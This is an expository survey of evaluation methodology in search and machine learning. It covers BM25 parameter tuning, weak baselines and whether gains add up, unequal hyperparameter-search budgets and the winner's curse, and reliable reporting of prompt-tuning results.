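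The paper describes its default parameters as strong, and the 0.009 average supports this. But those defaults were k1 = 8 and b = 0.7, with a square-root adjustment to the feature strengths, and k1 = 8 is not a normal default for ordinary words. The experiment therefore measures how much tuning adds to a good starting point for learned features, and doesn't estimate how far word-based BM25 falls short on BEIR.

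Tuning raises the new method's average on the same 14 datasets by only 0.009, from 0.527 to 0.536, but this changes one of the paper's rankings. Nomic, the dense retriever the method is built on, averages 0.530 when it compares vectors in the usual way, so tuning moves the new method from behind Nomic to ahead of it. Clavié and colleagues describe the two as essentially matched, which is fair.

Other methods on BEIR have equally close scores. In *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2024) reported averages over 18 datasets of 0.429 for BM25, 0.428 for the neural method uniCOIL and 0.424 for the dense retriever TAS-B. A change of 0.009 in any one of these averages could change the order. Kamalloo and colleagues also warn that such averages hide large differences between datasets. On Natural Questions, for example, uniCOIL scored 0.425 and BM25 scored 0.329.

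### Long queries and the BRIGHT baseline

A missing detail about the query can matter as much as the values of k1 and b. BRIGHT is a benchmark of 12 datasets whose questions require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that would help solve a maths problem. Its queries are long, averaging 44 to 200 tokens depending on the dataset. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2026), Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues tried to reproduce the published BM25 baseline with Anserini. They got an average nDCG@10 of 13.7 out of 100, compared with the published 14.5.

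They traced the difference to the way BRIGHT's creators had weighted the words of the query. Ordinary BM25 in Anserini counts a query word in proportion to how often it occurs. BRIGHT's creators had applied the BM25 formula to the query as well, as though it were another document. In this query-side version, the score for each shared word is

**IDF² × (term-frequency part for the document) × (term-frequency part for the query)**

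where both term-frequency parts use the same k1 and b, and the query's length factor compares it with the average document. Repeated query words therefore bring diminishing returns, much as they do with a small k3. The squared IDF also makes rare words count for more. If one word has four times the IDF of another, its weight from this factor is sixteen times as large.

With query-side weighting and exact document lengths, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues matched the published 14.5. With Lucene's rounded lengths they got 14.8. Query-side weighting moved BM25 from just behind BGE, a general-purpose dense retriever that scored 13.8, to a point ahead of it. It made no difference at the top of the ranking, where Reason-Embed-4B, a retriever its developers trained for this kind of question, scored 36.9.

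Query-side weighting raised the score on seven of the 12 datasets, lowered it on four and left it level on one. The score rose from 4.3 to 7.9 on Pony, a set of questions about a programming language, but fell from 16.5 to 15.2 on economics questions. Across all 12 datasets, the improvement in nDCG@10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). The improvement in recall@100, from 34.7 to 39.0, was clearer.

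Query-side weighting improved BM25 on BRIGHT but not on most other benchmarks. Over 75 tasks from six benchmark suites, including BRIGHT, it lowered average nDCG@10 from 35.1 to 34.3. The loss was 1.6 points on BEIR and 2.2 on MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark. A researcher who adopted the variant everywhere because it strengthened the BRIGHT baseline would have weakened BM25 in many other comparisons.

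Query length explains part of the pattern. On BRIGHT queries of fewer than 16 tokens, the two versions gave almost identical results. The differences grew with length, then shrank for very long queries, where the length correction dominated. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend query-side weighting for queries of roughly 16 to 256 tokens, but that range comes from BRIGHT alone. Averaging the two versions' normalised scores was safer. Over the 75 tasks, it raised recall@100 by 1.1 points without harming nDCG@10.

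All these runs used k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. BRIGHT has no development set, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues chose not to tune these parameters. They reproduced the baseline faithfully, but how much tuning would improve it remains unknown.

### Which score the sweep improves

*GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) also has long queries, and a BM25 sweep there raised one score but lowered another. The task is to search 6,308 articles of law for those cited in the official solutions to 283 Greek bar examination questions. The queries include the facts of a case and average 290 words, compared with 108 for the articles.

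Beta and colleagues started from the defaults of the rank_bm25 package, k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75. They swept k1 from 0.2 to 3 and b from 0 to 1, and kept the values with the highest recall@100. They ran the sweep on the original queries and again after a language model had reduced each query to legal keywords.

| Queries | Settings | Recall@100 | Recall@10 | nDCG@10 | nDCG@100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
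| Original | default | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Original | tuned | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten | default | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Rewritten | tuned | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

On the original queries, tuning raised recall@100 by 0.05 and lowered average precision by 0.02. On the rewritten queries, it raised recall@100 by 0.01 and lowered every other score. Recall@100 does not depend on the order of the top 100 articles, so a sweep that maximises it does not favour settings that rank relevant articles near the top.

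Beta and colleagues chose the settings on the full benchmark and call the results upper bounds. This is true for recall@100, the score they maximised, but not for average precision, because the grid included the defaults and a sweep for average precision would have done at least as well as those defaults.

Tuning raised BM25's recall@100 by 0.05, which moved it past one small dense retriever, EmbGemma-300M, at 0.38. BM25 remained far behind the best, Gemini-001, at 0.77. Rewriting the queries raised recall@100 by much more, about 0.23. Changing k1 or b can't make words match when queries and documents use different vocabularies, as everyday accounts of a dispute and articles of law do.

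Settings can also fail to transfer between sets of queries, even on the same documents. On the TREC 2020 queries for MS MARCO documents, Anserini's default BM25 scores 0.527 in nDCG@10, and its tuned version scores 0.509. Recall@100 also falls, from 0.611 to 0.593. A baseline listed as "tuned BM25" may therefore still be under-tuned if its settings were chosen for a different metric or different queries.

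## Whether gains over a weak baseline survive on a strong one

The reversal on BrowseComp-Plus is a recent case of a problem that researchers in document search have argued about since 2009. A new search method often adds a component, such as a list of synonyms or a neural network that reorders the results, to an existing engine. Its gain is additive if the component also improves a strong baseline. If it doesn't, people who already run a good search engine get nothing from it, however large the published gain.

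### Eleven years of gains without a trend

In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether published scores on TREC collections had improved over time. Each collection's documents, queries and relevance judgments stay fixed, so scores from 1999 and 2008 on the same collection are comparable. According to their companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), they went through every paper from the SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008) conferences and found 108 that reported scores on the main TREC collections. They plotted the scores before and after each improvement by year, next to the scores of the systems that originally took part in TREC.

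The plots showed no upward trend. Baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC event, and only three papers beat that event's best automatic system. Terrier, a free search package, scored 0.248 in average precision on the TREC 7 collection with BM25 and query expansion. That was higher than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

The best of many TREC entries may owe its score partly to luck, which makes it a harsh standard. Armstrong and colleagues replied that later researchers had years of extra time and, unlike the original entrants, could see the test queries. They also found that scores kept rising on one task, locating the key pages on a topic in a web collection, so the method could detect progress.

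Papers can report dozens of statistically significant gains while final scores show no upward trend, because a significance test compares a new system with its baseline regardless of how good that baseline was. If each paper starts from a plain engine and leaves out earlier papers' improvements, every gain can be real while final scores stay the same. In the survey, a paper's baseline score predicted its final score better than its publication year did.

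In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) showed that the plots make the stagnation look worse than it was. A TREC query has a short title, a longer description and a narrative, and the top original systems commonly used all three. Many later papers searched with the title alone. Published results repeatedly beat the best title-only system, and on two collections most of them did. Terrier's 0.248 also came from titles plus descriptions. The finding about weak baselines still holds after this correction, but the claim that search had not improved at all is much less secure.

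### How two real gains fail to add up

A flat trend doesn't prove that the improvements would fail to combine, since it would look the same if nobody had tried combining them. But there is a simple reason to doubt that they would combine well. In an invented example, a plain search engine answers 60 of 100 queries, and 20 of its 40 failures occur because the relevant document uses different words from the query, such as "automobile" instead of "car".

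One team adds a thesaurus, which repairs 10 of those 20 queries. Another adds words taken from the top search results, which repairs 12. Both teams compare their method with the plain engine and report their gains correctly, but nine of the queries they repair are the same.

| Engine | Queries answered | Gain over plain engine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | – |
| With thesaurus | 70 | 10 |
| With words from top results | 72 | 12 |
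| With both | 73 | 13 |

An engine that uses both the thesaurus and the words from the top results answers 73 queries, not the 82 that adding the published gains would give. The words from the top results already fix nine of the 10 queries that the thesaurus fixes, so the thesaurus adds only one.

 

An addition can also make a strong engine worse. Suppose the thesaurus also adds some wrong words, which spoil four queries on either engine. The plain engine still has a net gain of six queries, because the thesaurus repairs 10. The engine that already uses words from the top results has a net loss of three, because the thesaurus repairs only one.

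Tuning a baseline's settings can also fix the same problem as a new method. If BM25's b is too high for a collection, a new formula that penalizes long documents less will help, but so will lowering b.

Armstrong and colleagues switched standard techniques on and off in one search engine, Indri, to test whether the techniques' gains overlapped. The techniques included stemming (treating "dogs" as "dog"), query expansion and phrase matching. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the gains were additive on average but not always, and the benefit of each technique depended on which others were already on.

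### What tuning left of newer formulas

After Trotman and colleagues tuned every formula, BM25L and BM25+ led ordinary BM25 by only 0.004 and 0.010 in average precision on new queries. Three formulas from a different family, known as language models, scored between 0.334 and 0.343, slightly below BM25's 0.346.

Trotman and colleagues then applied the same settings to nine TREC test sets without retuning. BM25-adpt, which sets its own k1, came first on five of them, BM25L on two, and ordinary BM25 and one of the language models on one each. Formulas with fewer settings to carry over may have had an advantage. The researchers concluded that no formula was consistently best, and they cautioned that using a search engine designed for BM25 may have held the language models back.

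The gains from query expansion and stemming did add up. Expansion raised BM25's score from 0.346 to 0.365, and adding stemming raised it to 0.384. The best score among all the formulas rose from 0.356 to 0.376 with expansion, then to 0.405 with both. These techniques let a query match documents that the original words would miss, which a new way of weighting the same words cannot do. But the expansion method that helped BM25 lowered the scores of all three language models, so even this gain depended on the baseline.

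### When the new method is the one left untuned

Kharazmi and colleagues ran the largest direct test of additivity, using methods that diversify search results. If someone searches for "jaguar", which could mean the car or the animal, these methods reorder the results so that the top few cover both. They applied nine variants to 71 baselines, each a set of results that a research group had submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2011. They classed 19 baselines as weak, 42 as medium and 10 as strong, using a version of nDCG that rewards variety.

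The methods worked best when they used TREC's list of each query's meanings. With that list, they significantly improved at least 17 of the 19 weak baselines but at most three of the 10 strong ones. Methods without the list did worse, and one that took meanings from a web directory made eight of the 10 strong baselines significantly worse. The strong results still had room to improve, since a perfect reordering scored about 24% higher on average than the methods' output. Kharazmi and colleagues concluded that additivity "almost never occurred".

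Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, repeated part of the experiment and reached a different conclusion by tuning one parameter. The method xQuAD scores each document as

**(1 − λ) × relevance to the query + λ × coverage of meanings not yet covered**

Kharazmi and colleagues had used λ = 0.9 for every baseline, which gives the relevance score a weight of only 0.1. Akcay and colleagues chose λ separately for each baseline, always using different queries from the ones they tested on. The table shows how many baselines xQuAD significantly improved.

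| Experiment | Weak (of 19) | Medium (of 42) | Strong (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazmi and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | 18 | 25 | 1 |
| Akcay and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | 17 | 33 | 3 |
| Akcay and colleagues, λ tuned for each baseline | 19 | 36 | 7 |

Tuning λ mattered most for the strong baselines, probably because their relevance scores contained more useful information. But when Akcay and colleagues replaced each strong baseline's own relevance scores with BM25 scores, as Kharazmi and colleagues had done, tuning λ improved only three of the 10.

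In the original experiment, the new method had a tuning shortfall, which made an additive gain look non-additive. A test of additivity therefore needs a tuned baseline and a new method tuned for that baseline.

The second experiment doesn't show that diversification is additive in general. It covered only methods that use TREC's list of meanings, which a real search engine wouldn't have, and didn't retest the methods that had harmed strong baselines. The strong and weak baselines were also run on different queries, since nine of the 10 strong ones came from 2011 and none of the weak ones did.

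### Neural ranking and the RM3 baseline

By 2018, many papers reported that neural networks ranked documents better than older methods. Lin took two papers from the previous two months, without naming them, and swept the parameters of older methods on Robust04, a collection both papers had used. It has about half a million news articles and 250 queries.

His main baseline was BM25 with RM3, a form of query expansion from 2004. RM3 relies on pseudo-relevance feedback, which Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, describe as simply assuming that the top-ranked documents are relevant. It works in four steps:

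1. Search with the original query.
2. Take the top N documents and find the M words that are most prominent in them.
3. Mix those words with the original query, giving the original a weight of λ.
4. Search again with the new, weighted query.

In the query "heart attack", each word has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the top documents suggest "heart" with a weight of 0.4, "cardiac" with 0.3, "infarction" with 0.2 and "attack" with 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the new query are 0.45 for "heart", 0.3 for "attack", 0.15 for "cardiac" and 0.1 for "infarction". The query can now find an article that mentions only cardiac infarction. If the top documents are off the subject, though, the added words move the search further from it.

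Lin's grid had 760 combinations of k1 and b and 27,500 combinations of N, M and λ. He chose settings on some queries and tested them on others, using the same splits as each paper. These are the average precision scores:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Best neural method in the paper | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's BM25 with RM3 | 0.2973 | 0.2956 |

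The tuned baseline matched the neural method in Paper 1 and beat the one in Paper 2. Lin acknowledged that one of Paper 1's baselines was well tuned, and that Paper 2 used Robust04 mainly for context and improved on earlier neural models.

Lin thought his baselines were stronger mainly because of the effort spent on tuning. Judging from his figures, though, including RM3 seems to have mattered more on this collection than sweeping k1 and b. RM3 added more than 0.04, whereas Kamphuis and colleagues later got 0.2531 from Lucene's BM25 at Anserini's default settings, which is no worse than Lin's swept BM25.

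Lin acknowledged that two hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is. He called his claims "existentially (not universally) quantified", meaning that some papers have weak baselines, not that all do. He also limited his argument to methods trained without the click records that large search companies hold.

*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed papers from 2005 to 2018 and found 109 that reported average precision on Robust04. In 36 of them, the baseline was below 0.258, the median for the original TREC systems that searched with titles only. In 65, including 12 of the 18 neural papers, even the best result was below RM3 at Anserini's default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a non-neural method in 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or other matters and weren't trying to raise the score.

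A method tested against a weak baseline may still be useful, so Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to the tuned BM25 with RM3. Each model rescored the documents RM3 retrieved, and the final score was a weighted average of the model's score and RM3's.

| Added to BM25 with RM3 | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3033 | – |
| CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
| DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
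| KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0032). DRMM's developers had originally reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279, and about half of that gain remained on the stronger baseline.

The other four results are weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues had only 249 judged queries, trained for at most five passes through the data, and used one software package's versions of the models. They suggested that so few judgments may not be enough to train models that match texts by meaning, while DRMM relies more on matching words. As in the diversification experiments, poor training can make it look as if a new method's gains don't carry over to a strong baseline.

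### Pretrained language models

The gains became much clearer once researchers used language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. In *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019) tested one such model, Google's BERT, on the same collection, with the same tuned baseline and query splits. BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, so they used it to score each sentence separately, then combined the top three sentence scores with the document's original score.

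BERT raised average precision from 0.3033 to 0.3278 (p < 10⁻⁷). This gain of 0.0245 was about twice DRMM's on the same baseline and as large as DRMM's originally reported gain over plain BM25. However, it depended on the additional training data. The model that scored 0.3278 had also trained on relevance judgments for tweets, and BERT reached only 0.3102 when trained on questions and answers instead of tweet judgments.

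Other groups found similar improvements. Dai and Callan (2019), in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*, reported that on Robust04, BERT significantly beat a method that learns to combine hand-designed ranking features. Lin, Nogueira and Yates report that BERT-based systems from several teams did substantially better than earlier neural models at TREC 2019. That result is harder to attribute to one group's choice of baseline.

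In December 2019, Lin withdrew his scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, which he called a recantation, citing the progress of the preceding months. New evidence about BERT doesn't fix the flawed comparisons in the older papers, and BERT's score of 0.3278 was still below the 0.3686 from 2009.

### Text written by language models

The same question has since come up for methods that use a language model to add words to a query or document. In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller and colleagues (2023) tested 11 such techniques with 24 search models on 12 datasets. Weak models improved, but the gains shrank as the original model got stronger, and strong models generally got worse. Weller and colleagues suggested that the added text helps find relevant documents but makes it harder to tell the best ones apart. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex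 Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern, with every rewriting technique harming the best model it tested.

Added text may help strong models less partly because they already use the information it supplies. In *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026), a language model wrote extra text for each passage before indexing. BM25 gained 8.7 points, while two dense retrievers each gained less than a point. Dense retrievers can already match different words with similar meanings, but BM25 matches only the words themselves. A combination of BM25 and a stronger dense retriever still gained 4.6 points on one dataset, although that dense retriever gained little on its own.

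The quality of the added text also matters. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching images and text together, tested query expansions from models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smaller model's expansions made a strong retriever worse, but the larger model's improved both strong and weak retrievers. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (2026) also found that expansion improved SPLADE-v3. A method's failure on one strong baseline therefore doesn't rule out that a better version of it would help.

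## How unequal search budgets create a gain

A published score is usually the best of several attempts, and the best of many attempts is higher on average than the best of a few. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, it will probably report a gain even when the two methods are equally good.

### The expected best of n trials

Suppose each trial uses a random setting, so the scores are independent draws from one distribution. If a single trial has probability P of scoring at most v, the best of n trials scores at most v with probability Pⁿ, because all n scores must be at most v. For example, if each trial has a 5% chance of reaching some high score, the chance that at least one of n trials reaches it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one trial, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50.

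The expected best score weights each possible score v by the probability that it is the highest of the n:

**expected best of n = sum over v of v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]**

For continuous scores the sum becomes an integral. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the results are:

| Trials | Expected best, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
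| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If scores across settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 50 randomly chosen settings will score 2.25 points higher on average than a single random setting, even when the two methods being compared are identical. This gap is proportional to the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the best of 100 settings will beat a single setting by about half a point on average.

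Most of the benefit comes from the early trials. Going from one trial to 10 adds 1.54 points, while going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.97. A baseline tuned with even a small sweep is therefore at much less of a disadvantage than one run only once.

The normal distribution is only a rough guide. For many methods, a lot of settings score close to the maximum and a long tail of others fail badly, so large budgets may add less than the table suggests. An untuned baseline that uses a package's default setting will also usually do better than one with a random setting.

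### Better settings and selection luck

The winning trial usually combines a better setting with some luck from its seed or validation set. Suppose the settings differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The variances add to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the table.

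With normal distributions, the winner's lead over the mean splits in proportion to these variances. The best of 50 trials scores 2.25 points above the mean, of which 64%, or 1.44 points, comes from a better setting. The other 0.81 points are luck, and they disappear when someone reruns the winning setting with a new seed on fresh data. This drop is called the winner's curse.

A fresh test set removes the 0.81 points but leaves the 1.44. Authors can handle their test data perfectly and still publish a gain that comes from unequal budgets. The 1.44 points are part of the difference between the two tuning shortfalls in the identity for the reported gain.

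### Score as a function of budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers publish the expected best validation score at every budget up to the number of trials they ran. The paper estimates this score with the formula above, using the fraction of completed trials that scored at most v as the probability. Plotting the scores requires no extra training runs, because it uses results that researchers normally throw away.

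Their first example was classifying sentences from film reviews into five classes of sentiment. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network. The best validation accuracies were 39.8% and 40.5%, so an ordinary results table would rank the neural network first. But logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials. It was also much faster to train, taking 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor compared with 39 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU) for the neural network.

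The second example concerned ELMo, a pretrained language model that supplies word representations to other models. An earlier study had found that keeping ELMo fixed worked better than training it further on the new task. Dodge and colleagues got the same result with a budget of six hours to a day. With ten days, further training worked better. With less than two hours, an older and simpler set of word vectors beat both.

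They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning it would take to match published scores. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a word-overlap baseline matched its published accuracy after about two random trials. DGEM, the model SciTail's creators had proposed, needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model clearly beat its published score, and which model scored highest depended on the budget.

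These estimates don't show how many trials the original authors ran. The SciTail paper gave no search space, so Dodge and colleagues chose one, and they suspected that the original authors had tuned by hand. Readers can seldom check, because few papers report these details. In a random sample of 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of trials and only 8% reported the range of values searched.

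Unequal budgets undermine a result only when the method with the larger budget wins, because the reason could be the method, the budget or both. If the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials would not undo the win.

### The correction to the estimate

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average whenever the budget is more than one trial and the scores vary. This happens because the formula treats the completed trials as if they were the whole distribution, so it can draw the same trial more than once.

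Suppose three trials scored 70, 71 and 72. For a budget of three, the original formula includes cases such as drawing the 70 three times, and it gives an expected best of 71.67. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over every set of different trials that matches the budget in size. Only one set has three trials, so their estimate is 72. For a budget of two, the original formula gives 71.44 and theirs gives 71.67.

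This bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation based on real results from two document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original estimate ranked the worse one higher on average for budgets of 20 to 25. By a budget of 20, 95% confidence intervals computed in the usual way contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their original estimate was biased but defended it. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate varied more from sample to sample than the biased one and had a higher average squared error. They also ran 100 trials each of a neural network and a simpler linear model, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. Using the unbiased estimate on these samples led to choosing the worse model more often.

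In that last test, the budget equalled the number of trials in the sample, so the unbiased estimate was the highest score observed. The result is therefore also evidence against the common practice of comparing each method's single best score. The two estimates nearly agree when the budget is much smaller than the number of trials, so the early part of a published curve is more reliable than its end.

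### Language models in 2017

By 2017, several new designs had overtaken the LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network from 1997, on standard tests of language modelling. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. An automatic tuner adjusted six or seven hyperparameters for each model, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Tuning a four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

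The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The published models have 24 to 28 million parameters and the retuned ones have 24 million.

| Design | Best published | Retuned | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

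The LSTM moved from last to first. Melis and colleagues thought the RHN improved least because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they called nearly unavoidable when developing a model. They couldn't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM. Their LSTM also differed in design from the published ones, such as by having extra connections that skip layers, so tuning doesn't account for all of the 10.7 points.

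A one-layer LSTM retuned on Wikitext-2, a second collection, scored 65.9 there, against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN (lower is better). With settings tuned on the Penn Treebank, the same LSTM scored 76.3, which would have put it last. On a third collection, Enwik8, the LSTM and the RHN were almost tied and NAS was behind both, but Melis and colleagues limited training to about a tenth of what the original RHN had received.

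With so many trials, the winning settings could have scored well partly by luck, so Melis and colleagues retrained them with new seeds to measure the effect. The tuner's validation scores were better than the average of these reruns by about one standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, the expected advantage from luck alone would have been more than three standard deviations. Luck was therefore a small part of the LSTM's improvement, and the researchers judged a gap of 1 point between models to be reliable. The LSTM's leads of 1.4 points over NAS and 3.9 over the RHN are both larger than that.

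*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported the same pattern. Its well-tuned plain LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, about a point better still, using a different training algorithm and no automatic tuner.

### Image generators with 100 trials each

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks are trained against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers have proposed many variants since the first GAN in 2014, and most of them change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

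In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GANs on four image datasets. They used nearly the same network for all seven and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each GAN on each dataset. They then retrained with each best setting 50 times, using new seeds, and averaged the scores, which removed most of the effect of the seed. Reproducing the experiments would take almost seven years on one GPU.

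Their score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them. Lower is better. These are the results for four of the GANs:

| GAN | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
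| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

The ranking of the seven GANs depended on the dataset, with WGAN GP the best on faces and the worst on digits. It also depended on the search budget. Lucic and colleagues plotted the expected best FID against the number of trials and found that a weaker GAN with a large budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. They concluded that reporting only the best FID is meaningless, and that authors should compare the distribution of best scores at a fixed budget.

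"Are GANs Created Equal?" reported no evidence that any variant consistently beat NS GAN, which dates from the original 2014 paper. WGAN's average score was better than NS GAN's on all four datasets, although the difference was negligible on MNIST and small on CIFAR-10. But WGAN was less reliable. When the researchers narrowed the search using results from Fashion-MNIST, the hyperparameter ranges they found for NS GAN carried over to other datasets better than those for WGAN.

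The study has its own flaw, since it selected settings by their FID against test images. All seven GANs had this advantage, so it probably affected their scores more than their ranking.

### Choosing where to search

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't make a comparison fair if the range of hyperparameter values searched favours one of them. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reached opposite conclusions from the same methods and data by changing only the search space.

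They began by repeating a well-known 2017 experiment that compared algorithms for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Adam, which adapts the step size for each network parameter, did worse than two simpler algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Heavy Ball. The experiment had tuned Adam's learning rate but left its other hyperparameters at their defaults.

Adam divides each step by a measure of recent gradients plus ε, a usually tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is enormous, the divisor is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball. When Cooper and colleagues included values of ε around 10¹² in the search, Adam matched SGD and Heavy Ball.

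The original conclusion was about adaptive algorithms in general, which include Adam with a large ε, though one could object that Adam no longer behaves like Adam at that setting. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small ε, might have avoided the contradiction.

Their other example uses no unusual values. They trained a language model ten times with each combination of algorithm (Nesterov or Heavy Ball) and learning-rate grid. Nesterov performed better with the grid 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, but Heavy Ball performed better with 10, 20, 30 and 40. The shorter grid contains only values from the longer one, so Nesterov's best learning rate was probably among the five it omits. The longer grid is better evidence in this case, but a reader who saw only the shorter one would have no sign of a problem. Repeated runs and significance tests don't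 help, because they measure variation between seeds, not between search spaces.

Cooper and colleagues call a comparison deceptive if someone with a given amount of computing time could make it support either conclusion by choosing the search space. To prevent this, they divide a large random search into groups and accept a conclusion only if the groups agree. They proved that this method works when the permitted search distributions can differ only by a limited amount.

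They tried a looser version of the procedure on the CIFAR-10 comparison, with 200 runs per algorithm and 10,000 small random samples of those runs. Stochastic gradient descent did not beat Adam in 79% of the samples. That is enough to conclude that it does not beat Adam if the required agreement is 75%, but not if it is 80%. The procedure guards against contradictory conclusions but can't guarantee that an accepted conclusion is true.

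### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

Developers now also tune the prompt, or instructions, they give a language model. They try many prompts on benchmark questions and report the score of the best one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this leads to a wrong conclusion about whether tuning beat the default prompt.

The study tested eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Two tuning programs, a random search and a package called DSPy, each ran at four budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons. Each tuning run produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers then tested on separate questions.

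The naive report is the highest score that any shortlisted prompt gets on those questions. The researchers' alternative, SIREN, works in four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Use these weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat for ten splits and average the results.

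They judged each verdict against a reference score calculated from 100,000 random splits of the same results. The table also includes a hard-choice version of repeated splitting, which picks the single best prompt on one half and scores only that prompt on the other. The last two columns show how many percentage points each method was above the reference on average.

| Questions and tuner | Naive verdicts correct (of 44) | SIREN verdicts correct (of 44) | Naive score, excess | Hard-choice score, excess |
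|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | 21 | 42 | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Maths, DSPy | 33 | 43 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Law, random search | 15 | 42 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 | 40 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

The naive report gave the wrong verdict in 67 of the 176 comparisons (38%), and SIREN gave the wrong verdict in nine (5%). An exact tie with the default counts as wrong.

The 38% overstates the effect of luck, because the reference is close to the average score of the shortlist, and someone who deploys only the best prompt should expect to do better than that. The reference uses the same weights as SIREN, which are only slightly larger for higher-scoring prompts. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 35% get weights of about 49% and 51%. Zhang and colleagues note that the excess can include this difference between reporting rules as well as error.

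The hard-choice scores come from questions that played no part in choosing the prompt, so selection luck doesn't inflate them, yet they are still above the reference. The naive scores are 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the hard-choice scores in every row. This difference is a better estimate of the luck, though perhaps slightly too high, because choosing on half the questions finds a slightly worse prompt.

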